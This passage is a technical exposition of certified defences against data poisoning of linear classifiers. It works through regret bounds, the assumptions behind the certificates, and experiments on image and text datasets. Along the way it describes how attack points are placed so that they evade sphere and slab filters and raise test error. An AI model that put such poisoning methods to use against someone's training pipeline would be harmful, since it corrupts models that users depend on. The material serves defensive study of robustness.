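Suppose η = 0.2 and ties again go to yx = −5. At positive weights up to 1, the worst point is yx = −5, and the combined gradient lowers the weight by 0.05 per round. At negative weights, the worst point is yx = 7, and the weight rises by 0.55. The weight goes from 0 to −0.05, jumps to 0.5, falls back to −0.05 over eleven rounds and jumps again. After 25 rounds, the algorithm has collected 23 points at −5 and 2 points at 7.

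A learner trained on this mixture can't get below a loss of 1.248, so the gap is 0.002. The two points at 7 make it harder for the learner to reduce its loss by switching to a negative weight. Without them, 25 points at −5 would force a loss of only 1.2. The proportion of points came from the learner's updates rather than being set in advance.

The mixture also forces slightly more training loss than the best attack in the earlier table, which put all 25 points at yx = −4.1 and forced a training loss of 1.244. But the mixture does less harm, since the learner ends up at θ = −0.2 with a clean loss of 1.2, compared with 1.244 under the earlier attack.

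### A reviewer's questions about the attack

A conference reviewer at first doubted the lower bound in the paper by Steinhardt and colleagues because the reviewer had confused two meanings of D_p. It stands for an arbitrary attack in the definition of M and for the algorithm's output in Proposition 1.

The same reviewer asked why the points from the first εn rounds should make a good attack. The reviewer suggested that it might be better to run the algorithm until it converges and then use either εn copies of the last point or the last εn points.

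The regret guarantee covers the whole collection of points, but not the last point alone. In the run with ε = 0.25, the last point is at yx = −5, and 25 copies of it would force a loss of 1.2. If the run had stopped in a round that picked yx = 7, 25 copies of that point would have forced no loss, because a weight of 1 fits both them and the clean data perfectly.

The reviewer's other suggestion, to use the last εn points, is sound. The first few points are chosen against a model that has learned almost nothing, as the tie in round 1 illustrated. Koh and colleagues later added a "burn-in" to the algorithm, which discards the points from a number of initial rounds. The regret argument still applies to the remaining rounds, but the guarantee may be up to twice as weak because the learner now starts from an arbitrary place in the ball instead of its centre.

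### How fast the regret shrinks

Proposition 1 holds for any online learning algorithm, so what remains is to bound the regret of a particular one. For their own algorithm, Steinhardt and colleagues state the following bound as Theorem 2:

Regret(T) ≤ ρ²/(2η) + Σ ‖g_t‖²/(2κ_t)

The paper gives no proof. According to the paper, the known results for dual averaging don't apply directly because the algorithm adjusts κ as it runs to keep the model in the ball, and the details are beyond the paper's scope. In the ten-round example, the bound is 2.5 + 1.0 = 3.5, and the actual regret is 1.6.

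Since κ_t is never below 1/η, a step size η proportional to 1/√T makes the average regret shrink at least as fast as 1/√T. If the gradients keep pushing the model against the surface of the ball, κ_t grows in proportion to t, so the terms of the sum shrink like 1/t and the average regret falls faster, as log(T)/T.

Projected online gradient descent can replace the update in step 4 and has a proven guarantee. It moves the model from θ_t to θ_t − ηg_t and, if the result lies outside the ball, replaces it with the nearest point in the ball. As long as the model stays inside the ball, the two methods take identical steps.

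The proof tracks the distance from the current model to an arbitrary fixed model u in the ball. Moving to the nearest point of the ball never increases this distance, so

‖θ_(t+1) − u‖² ≤ ‖θ_t − ηg_t − u‖² = ‖θ_t − u‖² − 2η⟨g_t, θ_t − u⟩ + η²‖g_t‖²

Convexity gives f_t(θ_t) − f_t(u) ≤ ⟨g_t, θ_t − u⟩, because a convex function never runs below its tangent. Combining the two inequalities,

f_t(θ_t) − f_t(u) ≤ (‖θ_t − u‖² − ‖θ_(t+1) − u‖²)/(2η) + (η/2)‖g_t‖²

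When these inequalities are added up over all rounds, each distance cancels against the same distance in the next round, and only the first and last remain. The last has a minus sign, so dropping it is safe. The first is ‖u‖², because the algorithm starts at zero. If G is an upper limit on the length of the gradients, then

Regret(T) ≤ ‖u‖²/(2η) + ηG²T/2 ≤ ρ²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

where u is now the best model in hindsight. *A regret minimization approach to fixed-point iterations* (2025) contains the same bound in a slightly different notation. In the ten-round example, u = 1, so the middle expression (with the actual gradients of length 0.5) is 0.625 + 1.0 = 1.625, hardly above the actual regret of 1.6.

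A large η makes the first term small and the second large. The best compromise is η = ρ/(G√T), which makes both equal to ρG√T/2. The average regret is then at most

ρG/√T

This choice of η requires knowing T in advance, which we do here because the budget determines T. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* proves a bound for shrinking steps that can be set without knowing T, but for a ball that bound is three times as large.

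No algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general. The textbook shows that every online learner incurs regret proportional to √T on some sequences of loss functions, even if the opponent draws the functions at random from a fixed distribution. The poisoning attacker has less freedom than the opponent in that theorem, because all the functions f_t share the same clean loss, so the actual gap can be much smaller.

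The bound on average regret can shrink faster than 1/√T if the functions are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards by at least some amount α > 0 in every direction. The hinge loss is made of straight pieces, so it is not strongly convex, but it becomes so when a penalty on the squared length of θ is added, as in the version by Koh and colleagues. With a step size of 1/(αt), the regret is then at most G²(1 + log T)/(2α). For G = 1 and α = 0.1, the average regret is at most 0.089 after 390 rounds and 0.012 after 3,902. Ten times as many rounds reduce this bound by a factor of more than seven, compared with about three for the 1/√T bound.

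### What the guarantee is worth in numbers

The number of rounds equals the number of poisoned points, so the guarantee is weakest when the budget is small. The following table gives ρG/√T for the 13,007 images of ones and sevens and for Dogfish, a smaller image dataset in the same paper, assuming that ρG = 1:

| Clean points | Budget ε | Rounds T | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,007 | 0.30 | 3,902 | 0.016 |
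| 13,007 | 0.03 | 390 | 0.051 |
| 1,800 | 0.30 | 540 | 0.043 |
| 1,800 | 0.03 | 54 | 0.136 |

An attacker who controls only a few percent of the data is the more realistic threat, and for that attacker the theory allows a larger gap. For very small budgets, a cruder argument guarantees a smaller gap. Under any attack, the learner's loss is at least the lowest loss that any model achieves on the clean data alone. If the defender evaluates U at the model that achieves it, the bound exceeds this loss by ε times the model's worst loss on any permitted point. With ε = 0.01 and a worst loss of 3, the gap is at most 0.03, while the regret guarantee for 130 rounds is 0.088.

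The value ρG = 1 is only illustrative. For the hinge loss, G can be as large as the average length of the clean inputs plus ε times the length of the longest permitted input, and ρ depends on how strongly the defender regularises. In the ten-round example, the actual gap was 0.10, but with ρ = 2 and G = 1.7, the gap is only guaranteed to be at most 1.08. That bound is useless because it exceeds the certificate itself, which is 0.70.

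A defender therefore has little reason to rely on the formula for a particular dataset. After the run, they can train a model on the clean data plus the collected attack to find A, then subtract A from U*. Steinhardt and colleagues propose monitoring the gap this way. Training has to get close to the minimum loss, because any excess over A makes the gap look smaller than it is. The regret bound adds a guarantee that the gap closes as the dataset grows, whatever the data look like.

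### Running for longer than the budget

The algorithm can run for more than εn rounds. U* remains a valid bound on M however long it runs, and more rounds can lower it but never raise it. With a budget of 390 points, running 3,900 rounds instead of 390 improves the guarantee from 0.051 to 0.016 (again with ρG = 1).

However, the collected points no longer form an attack that anyone could carry out. There are now 3,900 of them, and the proof requires each to count as εn/T of a point, which here is one tenth. The loss that such a fractional attack forces is a lower bound on the minimum of U, but it may be higher than M, because M allows only whole points.

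How much this matters depends on the data. In the example with ε = 0.25, a long run puts 11/12 of the poison at yx = −5 and 1/12 at yx = 7, or about 22.9 and 2.1 points, which forces a loss of exactly 1.25. Rounding to 23 and 2 points lowers the loss only to 1.248. It matters more in the earlier example with a single poisoned point, where the best fractional attack puts half a point at each of the two permitted inputs and forces a loss higher by ε than any real attack can.

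Proposition 1 also limits this discrepancy. A run of exactly εn rounds yields a real attack, and both M and the minimum of U lie between A and U*, so M and that minimum differ by at most ρG/√(εn). For a fixed budget ε, the advantage of fractional points therefore disappears as the dataset grows.

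## What do the three approximations cost?

The regret guarantee only limits the gap between U* and the minimax loss M. Defenders care about the test loss of the model they train, and M approximates that loss in three steps. Step (i) replaces the test loss with the loss on the clean training data, step (ii) adds the loss on the poisoned points, and step (iii) assumes that the filter removes no clean points that matter. Step (ii) can only make the certificate loose, but steps (i) and (iii) can make it false.

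### Can the test loss exceed the training loss?

Step (i) fails if an attacker can make the model overfit. Suppose every email in a spam dataset contains a unique serial number that counts as a word. A model can then fit each clean training email through its serial number alone, whatever weights it gives to ordinary words. If the poison corrupts those weights, the clean training loss may stay at zero while the model misclassifies new emails, whose serial numbers it has never seen.

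A cap on the length of θ limits how much the serial numbers can lower the loss. Fitting n emails through their serial numbers takes n weights of size 1, and a list of n such weights has length √n, which is 114 for 13,007 emails. If the length of θ is at most ρ = 2, the serial numbers can lower the average loss by at most ρ/√n, or 0.018. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the same ratio as a limit on the complexity of linear models with capped weights, for inputs of length 1 or less.

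For the general case, Steinhardt and colleagues borrow a theorem from Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari, in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the clean data, every model θ in the ball of radius ρ satisfies

|L(θ) − (1/n) L(θ; D_c)| ≤ E, where E = ρR(√(4/n) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)))

Here R is an upper limit on the length of the clean inputs. The bound has to hold for all models at once because the attacker sees the clean data before choosing the poison and can steer the learner towards a model whose training loss is misleadingly low. If step (iii) is accurate, U* + E is an upper bound on the test loss with probability 1 − δ.

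The formula makes E slightly too small for the hinge loss. Its last term comes from a theorem that requires an upper limit on the loss, and Kakade and colleagues set this limit to ρR. But the hinge loss is 1 when the weighted sum is zero, so the limit should be 1 + ρR. With δ = 0.05, the correction adds 0.011 to E for the 13,007 images of ones and sevens and 0.029 for the 1,800 images in Dogfish.

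For the ones and sevens, E is about 0.028ρR before the correction. The certificate for this dataset is below 0.1 even at ε = 0.3, so E is also below 0.1 only if ρR is under about 3.5. Steinhardt and colleagues report neither ρ nor R, and a conference reviewer complained that their submission omitted ρ, the step size and the filter thresholds.

We can still work out a minimum for E. A model with an average clean loss below 0.1 must have y⟨θ, x⟩ above 0.9 on at least one clean point. Since y⟨θ, x⟩ is at most ‖θ‖‖x‖, ρR must also be above 0.9. E is therefore at least 0.025 for the ones and sevens and 0.068 for Dogfish. With the correction, the theorem would nearly double the Dogfish certificate of about 0.1, whatever settings the experiment used.

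The actual E is probably much larger. Koh and colleagues used the same datasets and penalised large weights instead of capping them, and they do report the strength λ of the penalty. A penalty implies a cap. When the training objective is at its minimum, lengthening θ slightly must raise the penalty at least as fast as it lowers the average loss. The penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² rises at a rate of λ‖θ‖². The average loss can't fall faster than at a rate of 1, because each point contributes at most y⟨θ, x⟩ and stops contributing once that product exceeds 1. At the minimum the two rates balance, so ‖θ‖ ≤ 1/√λ, however the attacker chooses the poison. The following table uses this cap as ρ, with δ = 0.05 and without the correction:

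| Dataset | Clean points n | Penalty λ | Largest possible ‖θ‖ | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones and sevens | 13,007 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.28R |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.07R |
| Enron (emails) | 4,137 | 0.09 | 3.3 | 0.17R |
| IMDB (reviews) | 25,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.20R |

An image with 100 fully white pixels has a length of at least 10, and so does a text with 100 different words. With R = 10, E would be 2.8 for the ones and sevens, 1.7 for Enron and 2.0 for IMDB. These values are useless, since a model whose weights are all zero has a hinge loss of 1. For Dogfish, the result depends on the scale of the features, which come from a neural network.

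The theorem shows that step (i) becomes accurate as n grows, but at these sample sizes the evidence for it is experimental. Steinhardt and colleagues trained models on data poisoned by their attacks and measured the test loss. On the two image datasets, no attack they tried against the oracle filter raised the test error above 4%. This is good evidence about the models those attacks produced, but step (i) has to hold for every model an attacker could make the defender learn.

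Koh and colleagues provide some further evidence from Enron, where they kept their attacks fixed and varied the defender's λ from 0.009 to 0.9. If the attacks worked by causing overfitting, stronger regularisation should have reduced the damage, but against the sphere filter the test error generally rose. They conclude that their attacks don't exploit overfitting. However, they had optimised the attacks for λ = 0.09, so an attack designed for a weakly regularised model might still do so. Overfitting is also easier on Dogfish and IMDB, which both have more features than training points.

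Step (i) also assumes that the test data come from the same distribution as the clean training data. If they don't, the certificate can be false however large n is.

### How much does the poisoned loss add?

Step (ii) is always valid, and it adds little to the certificate when the model fits the poisoned points well. With 1,000 clean points and 30 poisoned ones, it adds 0.003 if the average loss on the poisoned points is 0.1, and 0.09 if it is 3. In the one-feature example with ten poisoned points, step (ii) accounted for the entire certificate of 0.6.

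Steinhardt and colleagues found that their image models fitted the poisoned points almost perfectly except at small budgets. They suggest that the model could fit any point that passed the filters without doing much worse on the rest, and that it did so once there were enough poisoned points for this to lower its overall training loss.

### What if the filter removes useful data?

Step (iii) replaces the real model θ̂, which the defender trains on the filtered data, with an imagined model θ̃, which also sees the clean points that the filter removed. We can calculate exactly what this costs. Write K for the clean points that the filter keeps, Q for the clean points it removes and P for the poisoned points that survive. Since θ̂ has the lowest possible loss on K ∪ P,

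L(θ̂; K ∪ P) ≤ L(θ̃; K ∪ P)

Adding L(θ̂; Q) to both sides gives the loss of θ̂ on all the clean data and the poison:

L(θ̂; D_c ∪ P) ≤ L(θ̃; D_c ∪ P) + L(θ̂; Q) − L(θ̃; Q)

The first term on the right is at most nM. Dropping the poison from the left and dividing by n gives

(1/n) L(θ̂; D_c) ≤ M + (1/n)(L(θ̂; Q) − L(θ̃; Q))

The possible error is thus the share of clean points that the filter removes, times the real model's average extra loss on them. If that extra loss is 1, the error is 0.05 when the filter removes 5% of the clean points and 0.30 when it removes 30%. The defender can't ignore these points, because the filter applies only to training data, and similarly unusual honest inputs will appear after deployment.

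A small example with two features shows that the certificate can be false. Of 100 clean emails, 95 have yx = (1, 0) and five unusual ones have yx = (0, 10). A fixed filter accepts values from −1 to 1 for the first feature and from −5 to 5 for the second, so it removes the five unusual emails. To compute the certificate, take the model θ = (1, 0.1), which has zero loss on all 100 clean emails. Its largest loss on any point the filter accepts is 2.5, at yx = (−1, −5), so U(θ) = 0.075 at ε = 0.03.

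Now the attacker adds three points at yx = (0, −5). The real defender sees only these and the 95 ordinary emails. The shortest θ with zero loss on all of them is (1, −0.2), so suppose the defender learns that one. Each of the five unusual emails then has a loss of 3, which makes the average clean loss 0.15, twice the certificate. If the defender had tested the filter without an attack, training on the 95 ordinary emails alone would have given θ = (1, 0) and an average clean loss of 0.05, which looks harmless. The larger loss appears only when an attacker adds points along the direction from which the filter has removed all the clean data.

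How likely this is depends on the thresholds. The example by Steinhardt and colleagues removes 30% of the data, compared with the 5% that Koh and colleagues chose. If the sphere and slab filters each remove 30%, together they remove between 30% and 60%.

This can mislead a defender who chooses the threshold with the lowest certificate. Tightening the filter shrinks the feasible set, which can only lower U, while the clean loss in U still includes every clean point. If a filter rejects everything, its certificate equals the lowest loss any model can achieve on the clean data, even though the real defender has nothing left to train on. A defender who compares thresholds should therefore also test a model trained on the filtered data on the clean points that the filter removed.

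When the filter depends on the data, the attacker can influence which clean points are in Q and can try to make the defender discard the most useful ones, which is impossible with a fixed filter. The error in step (iii) could therefore be larger than a test on clean data suggests. Koh and colleagues leave this strategy out of their attacks and acknowledge that doing so favours the defender.

### From hinge loss to classification errors

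The certificate bounds the hinge loss, which is never below the 0–1 error, so it also bounds the 0–1 error, but that bound can be very loose. If every point is on the correct side of the boundary with y⟨θ, x⟩ = 0.5, the average hinge loss is 0.5 but the model makes no mistakes. Halving all the weights would raise the loss to 0.75 without changing any predictions. In one attack by Steinhardt and colleagues on a data-dependent filter, the test hinge loss was 0.69 and the test error was 0.40.

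The hinge loss also gives the attacker power they would not have against a defender who minimised the number of errors directly. Suppose the best model misclassifies 10 of 1,000 clean points, and the attacker adds 30 points. That model makes at most 40 errors on the mixture, so the model with the fewest errors on the mixture also makes at most 40. Even if all of these are on clean points, the clean training error rises from 1% to at most 4%. Koh and colleagues argue in general that the increase can't exceed the budget ε. With the hinge loss, a few poisoned points can outweigh many clean ones because each poisoned point can have a large loss.

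Minimising the number of errors is computationally hard, so Koh and colleagues suggest training on a substitute loss that has an upper limit. Such a loss would not be convex, so the attacker could try to trap the learner in a bad local minimum, and the duality argument would no longer give a certificate.

### Choosing how strongly to regularise

If the defender penalises large weights instead of capping the length of θ, the upper bound also includes the penalty term. This term does not measure any harm to users, so including it loosens the bound on the clean loss.

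The certificate can also mislead a defender who is choosing ρ. A larger ρ gives the learner more models to choose from, so the minimum of U can only fall. The error E from step (i) grows in proportion to ρ, but U doesn't include it. A defender who picks the ρ with the lowest certificate would therefore always regularise as little as possible.

Defenders usually choose the regularisation strength λ by testing several values on held-out data. Koh and colleagues did this with clean data, but acknowledge that a real defender would have to use the poisoned mixture. The attacker can then influence λ as well as the model parameters θ, so a certificate for one fixed λ may not apply to the defender's final model.

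Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) study this problem in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*. Their defender has a small trusted dataset and chooses the regularisation strength λ to minimise the loss on it. The attacker knows this and chooses the poison to maximise the same loss. They tested the attack on logistic regression and neural networks that classify images. A fixed λ that was too high made the model underfit even without an attack, and one that was too low let the poison do more damage. When the defender learned λ from the trusted data, λ rose with the number of poisoned points, and the stronger regularisation partly offset the attack. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that studies with a fixed λ give too pessimistic a view of how robust these models are.

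Their method depends on the trusted data because ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the training set into parts for training and testing, would put poisoned points into both parts of every split. The results are also not upper bounds on the damage, because the attacks come from a gradient method that can miss the worst case.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Koh and colleagues, who saw more damage under stronger regularisation and suggest that defenders might want to use less of it. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say the two sets of results are not directly comparable because the threat models differ. The filter may be one difference that matters. In the experiments by Koh and colleagues, it had already removed the most extreme points, so regularisation had less to protect against and may mainly have stopped the model from fitting both the clean data and the remaining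 poison. Koh and colleagues also kept the attack fixed when they changed λ, whereas Carnerero-Cano and colleagues optimised the attack against a defender who adjusts λ.

A certificate can cover a defender who chooses λ using poisoned data. If the defender considers only ten values, they can compute a certificate for each one in advance and report the highest. Subject to steps (i) and (iii), that number is an upper bound whichever value the attacker leads them to choose.

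### Why the certificate belongs to the design stage

Computing U requires the clean points on their own. A defender who could separate them from the poison would not need the certificate, so it is useful only at the design stage, on datasets known to be clean. To apply the result to a new system, the developer must also assume that the new system's data resemble the dataset they tested. That is a strong assumption, because the same filters gave low certificates on images and much higher ones on text.

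A deployed defender can still use step (ii) after training. The total loss on the clean training points cannot exceed the total loss on the whole training set, which the defender can measure. If the filter removes no clean points, the average clean loss is at most 1 + ε times the average training loss. For example, if the average training loss is 0.05 and the attacker added at most 3% more points, the average clean loss is at most 0.0515. Koh and colleagues use the same inequality to design an attack. The bound doesn't require any data known to be clean, but it relies on step (i) and on a correct guess of the attacker's budget. It also comes too late to help choose a defence.

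Reviewers of the 2017 paper raised several of these issues. One wrote that the approximations left "loose ends" and asked for reassurance about the assumption that all attacks lie inside the feasible set. This assumption is harmless for a fixed filter, which deletes every point outside F, but the concern is justified for a data-dependent filter, because a point can shift the class means before the filter deletes it. Another reviewer warned against concluding that a model is robust because the method finds no weakness. That warning is right about other datasets and models, but it is too strong for the dataset on which the developer computed the bound, where a low certificate covers every attack within the budget if steps (i) and (iii) hold.

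A third reviewer thought that readers might misunderstand the word "certificate" because in complexity theory it means evidence that lets anyone verify a claim efficiently. The method does produce such evidence for the minimax loss. Anyone with the clean data and the model θ with the lowest U can recompute U(θ) and confirm that M is no higher. But no comparable evidence exists for the test loss, since nobody can verify steps (i) and (iii) by checking θ. Steinhardt and colleagues kept the word but describe their bounds as approximate and name these two steps as the assumptions the certificates depend on.

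## What did the bounds show when the filter was fixed?

Steinhardt and colleagues tested their method on two image datasets and two text datasets. The learner was always an SVM, and the defender combined the oracle versions of the sphere and slab filters.

| Dataset | Task | Clean training points | Features | Clean test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | handwritten ones vs sevens | 13,007 | 784 | 1% |
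| Dogfish | photographs of dogs vs fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1% |
| Enron | spam vs honest email | 4,137 | 5,116 | 3% |
| IMDB | positive vs negative film reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 12% |

The features of MNIST-1-7 are pixel values. The Dogfish features are the outputs of Inception-v3, an existing image-recognition network, and the features of the text datasets record which words occur in a document. The 2017 paper gives 5,166 words for Enron, but *Sever* (2018), a paper on robust training that Steinhardt co-wrote, gives 5,116 for the same number of emails. The earlier figure is probably a typing error.

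### Finding the worst permitted point

To find the worst permitted point for the current model θ, the algorithm solves the following problem for each label y and picks the label that gives the higher loss:

minimise y⟨θ, x⟩ over x

subject to ‖x − μ_y‖² ≤ r_y² and |⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ_−y⟩| ≤ s_y

The paper calls this a quadratic program, because the first constraint contains a squared distance.

With only these two constraints, we can solve it by hand. Let D be the distance between the class means. The slab filter then lets a point move at most h = s_y/D from its class mean along the line that joins the means. Split θ into a part along this line, with length p, and a part perpendicular to it, with length q. If the attacker moves a distance a along the line, at most √(r_y² − a²) is left for the perpendicular directions, so the attacker can lower y⟨θ, x⟩ by

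a·p + √(r_y² − a²)·q

Without the slab filter, the attacker's best choice is a = r_y·p/‖θ‖. If that is more than h, the filter limits the attacker to a = h, who then uses the rest of the radius in the perpendicular directions.

In the earlier two-feature example, the class means are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), r = 3.5 and s = 4, so D = 4 and h = 1. For the model θ = (1, 0.5), the worst loss is 2.91 with the sphere filter alone and 1.68 with both filters. For θ = (1, 0), which has no perpendicular weight, adding the slab filter reduces the worst loss from 2.5 to zero. A learner can therefore limit the damage from poisoning by keeping its weights close to the line through the class means, provided that such weights also fit the clean data.

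### The image datasets

Both image datasets were hard to poison. At ε = 0.3, the upper bound on the loss was still below 0.1. Steinhardt and colleagues certified a test error of at most 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish, subject to steps (i) and (iii). The test hinge loss was already 0.03 and 0.05 without any poison, which accounts for a good part of each certificate.

The certificates also imply that, in both datasets, a single linear classifier does well on the clean data and agrees with the label of every point an attacker could get past the filter. U(θ) includes ε times the worst loss on a permitted point, so a value of 0.07 at ε = 0.3 means that some model has a loss of at most 0.07/0.3 = 0.23 on every point the filter accepts. For Dogfish the bound is 0.33. Both bounds are below 1, so every accepted point is on the correct side of the model's boundary in each case.

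The algorithm produced an attack that forced a training loss matching the upper bound. On MNIST-1-7, most of the attack points ended up close to a single location on the edge of the feasible set, all in the negative class, although the attacker was free to spread them out. These points may not be valid images, because the optimisation ignored the limits on pixel values. The certificate still holds, because it covers all valid images, but an attacker limited to them may be unable to do as much damage.

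The paper compares the new attack with two simpler ones. One moves the poisoned points step by step in the direction that increases the test loss, a method that goes back to *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. In that 2012 paper, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov search for a damaging point while keeping the model an optimal solution of the SVM's training problem. The other attack copies clean points, flips their labels and keeps those that pass the filter. Both did clearly less damage than the new attack. No attack raised the test error on either dataset above 4%, although earlier researchers had successfully attacked both datasets without a filter.

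### Text and whole numbers

For text, word counts must be whole numbers, which turns the quadratic program into an integer program. Steinhardt and colleagues compute the upper bound with the convex relaxation described earlier, which allows fractional counts.

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 rare words all have the same harmful weight w, that their class means are close to zero, and that the sphere filter allows a squared distance of 10. A real document can contain at most ten of these words, which changes the score by 10w. A fractional document can contain 0.1 of each word. Its squared distance is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, so it passes the filter, but it changes the score by 100w. The advantage of fractional documents grows with the number of such words, so the relaxation can be very loose for a large vocabulary.

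The attack does need real documents, with whole-number word counts. For Enron, the paper uses Gurobi, a commercial solver, to find a good whole-number solution, though it may not be the best one. IMDB was too large even for that, so the attack starts from the fractional solution and rounds it at random. In the usual version, a count of 0.1 becomes 1 with a probability of 10% and 0 otherwise. This leaves the expected score unchanged but pushes the document away from the class mean. In the example, rounding gives about 100 words and a squared distance of about 100, ten times what the filter allows. The attacker therefore has to use a document with fewer harmful words.

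The resulting attack on IMDB was nevertheless the most damaging in the fixed-filter experiments. With ε = 0.03, or 750 reviews added to 25,000, the test error rose from 12% to 23%, even though every poisoned review had to pass the oracle filter. Simpler attacks would not have revealed this weakness. Flipping labels had little effect on IMDB, just as on the images, and the gradient attack doesn't work on discrete data. A developer who tested only label flipping could therefore not have told that IMDB was more vulnerable than the image datasets.

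This result is stronger evidence than the certificates because it doesn't depend on any of the three approximations, but it does depend on the model. In the referee reports published by NIPS (2017), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer correctly points out that a different model might withstand the same poisoned reviews. However, an attacker who knew about the new model would design new reviews for it, so testing it on the old ones would prove little.

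On both text datasets, the upper bound was far above the loss the attack caused. By Proposition 1, if the attacker could submit fractional documents, the algorithm's attack would come close to the relaxed bound, as it did on the images. The gap therefore comes from requiring word counts to be whole numbers. Either real documents can do much less harm than fractional ones, or the solver and the rounding missed much better attacks. So the worst case for Enron is unknown, but for IMDB the attack alone shows that the defence is inadequate, and only the size of the worst case is uncertain. Koh and colleagues later found stronger attacks on both datasets, so part of the gap was due to weak attacks.

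### Why some datasets are easier to poison

Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the difference to the distance between the class means and the size of the feasible set. On MNIST-1-7 the classes are far apart, so the slab filter keeps each class's poisoned points well away from the other class. On IMDB the class means are close together and the filters barely constrain the attacker.

Suppose the two classes are so close that some input x passes the filter with either label. Since y⟨θ, x⟩ cannot be positive for both labels, every model has a loss of at least 1 on x with one of the labels. The dual upper bound U(θ) is therefore at least ε plus the lowest possible clean loss, whatever weights the learner chooses. If the feasible set also extends far in directions where the model needs large weights, the worst loss can be much greater than 1.

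High dimension makes the feasible set large because the sphere filter has to leave room for ordinary variation. Suppose 10,000 words are unrelated to a review's sentiment and the count of each has a standard deviation of 0.1. A typical honest review then lies √(10,000 × 0.01) = 10 from its class mean, so the radius must be about 10 or the filter would discard much of the honest data. Honest reviews spread this distance over thousands of directions, but an attacker (ignoring the whole-number condition) can use all of it in one direction and place a point 100 standard deviations from the mean. With only 100 such words, the radius would be about 1 and the attacker could reach only 10 standard deviations. The extra words increase the radius without moving the class means further apart.

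### Measuring a dataset's resistance

In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) later tested this explanation on more datasets by running four leading attacks against linear classifiers without any filter. The attacks mostly did similar damage on a given dataset, but the damage varied widely between datasets, which suggests that the data matter more than the choice of attack.

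To explain the differences, they project all points onto the weight vector w of the model trained on clean data, so that each point becomes a single number ⟨w, x⟩. They then measure the separation (the distance between the two projected class means), the spread (the standard deviation within the classes), and the size (the distance between the highest and lowest values a permitted point can have). The following table shows their results for an SVM with ε = 0.03. Errors are percentages, and increases are in percentage points.

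| Dataset | Clean error | Increase under best attack | Separation / spread | Separation / size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, sixes vs nines | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, fours vs nines | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

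The datasets with high ratios resisted the attacks, and both versions of Enron, with the lowest ratios in the table, were by far the most vulnerable. For IMDB, separation divided by size is only 0.002. The clean error is a poor guide to vulnerability. Adult, a standard benchmark of tabular data, has the highest clean error but is hard to poison, while removing the borderline emails from Enron almost eliminates the clean error without making the dataset any safer. However, the ratios in the table include only test points that the clean model classifies correctly. With all test points included, Adult's ratio of separation to spread falls from 9.65 to 1.45.

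The theoretical argument is a simplified version of the dual upper bound. Suya and colleagues evaluate the bound at the model trained on clean data and replace the worst loss by an upper limit that depends only on the size of the feasible set. For the hinge loss, this gives

worst-case test error ≤ clean loss + ε(1 + size)

The size of the feasible set appears in the bound because the score of a permitted point can't exceed it as long as the model's boundary runs through the set. The first term is small when the classes are well separated and have little spread, and a small feasible set limits the second. They also work out the optimal attack exactly for a simple case with one feature and two bell-shaped classes. The attack places mislabelled points at the two ends of the permitted range and either flips the sign of the weight, as in the one-feature example above, or shifts the boundary.

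The correlation across seven datasets could have other causes, and Suya and colleagues do not claim to have established causation. But they also ran an experiment on MNIST-1-7 that changed only the feasible set. Pixel values normally lie between 0 and 1. When they allowed poisoned images to have values up to 10, poisoning raised the error by 15.6 percentage points instead of 2.4. In another experiment, they replaced images far from the boundary with copies of images close to it, and poisoning raised the error by 8.1 points instead of 2.4. This second change affected both ratios, so its result is harder to interpret.

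The same measurements help explain what the sphere and slab filters do. With 10% poison on MNIST-1-7, the filters cut the increase in error from 7.7 to 1.0 points but raised the clean error from 1.2% to 2.4%. With 3% poison on Enron, they raised the ratio of separation to size from 0.01 to 0.11 but only cut the increase in error from 31.9 to 25.6 points. The filters shrank the feasible set on both datasets but left the ratio of separation to spread unchanged, and that ratio is low on Enron.

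Better features can increase the separation. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish trucks from ships using features from several neural networks, some trained longer than others. As the networks improved, both ratios rose and the attacks did less damage. These experiments, like the Dogfish ones, assume that the attacker cannot poison the network that supplies the features.

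### Bounds without a filter

Suya and colleagues also computed the bound from the 2017 paper for undefended models, which gives an idea of how much the filters contributed to the earlier certificates. At a budget of 3%, the upper bound on the test error was 20.1% for MNIST-1-7 and 34.9% for Dogfish. With the oracle filters, the certificates had been 7% and 10% at a budget of 30%. The difference is large, although the numbers are not strictly comparable because the later bound also includes a penalty on large weights.

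The best attacks on the undefended models reached only 3.6% and 8.7%. Suya and colleagues suspect that the true worst case is well below the upper bounds, because the bounds measure hinge loss and the attacker in the bound maximises it, which widens the gap between that loss and actual errors. The attacks may also be weak. Suya and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an optimal attack never does less damage when its budget grows, but several of the attacks they tested on Enron did less damage with more poison, so those attacks cannot have been optimal.

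Their results on Dogfish also cast doubt on step (i), the assumption that training and test loss are close. When they gave the attacker access to the test images, 3% poison raised the error to 6.5% on the clean training images and 31.8% on the test images. Even with 0.1% poison, about two images, the test error rose from 0.8% to 9.5%, while the training error was only 0.8%. A bound on the training loss would have missed most of this damage. These models had no filter, so the result does not carry over directly to the 2017 experiments. Still, Dogfish has 1,800 images and more features than images, so its 10% certificate is less trustworthy than the 7% for MNIST-1-7.

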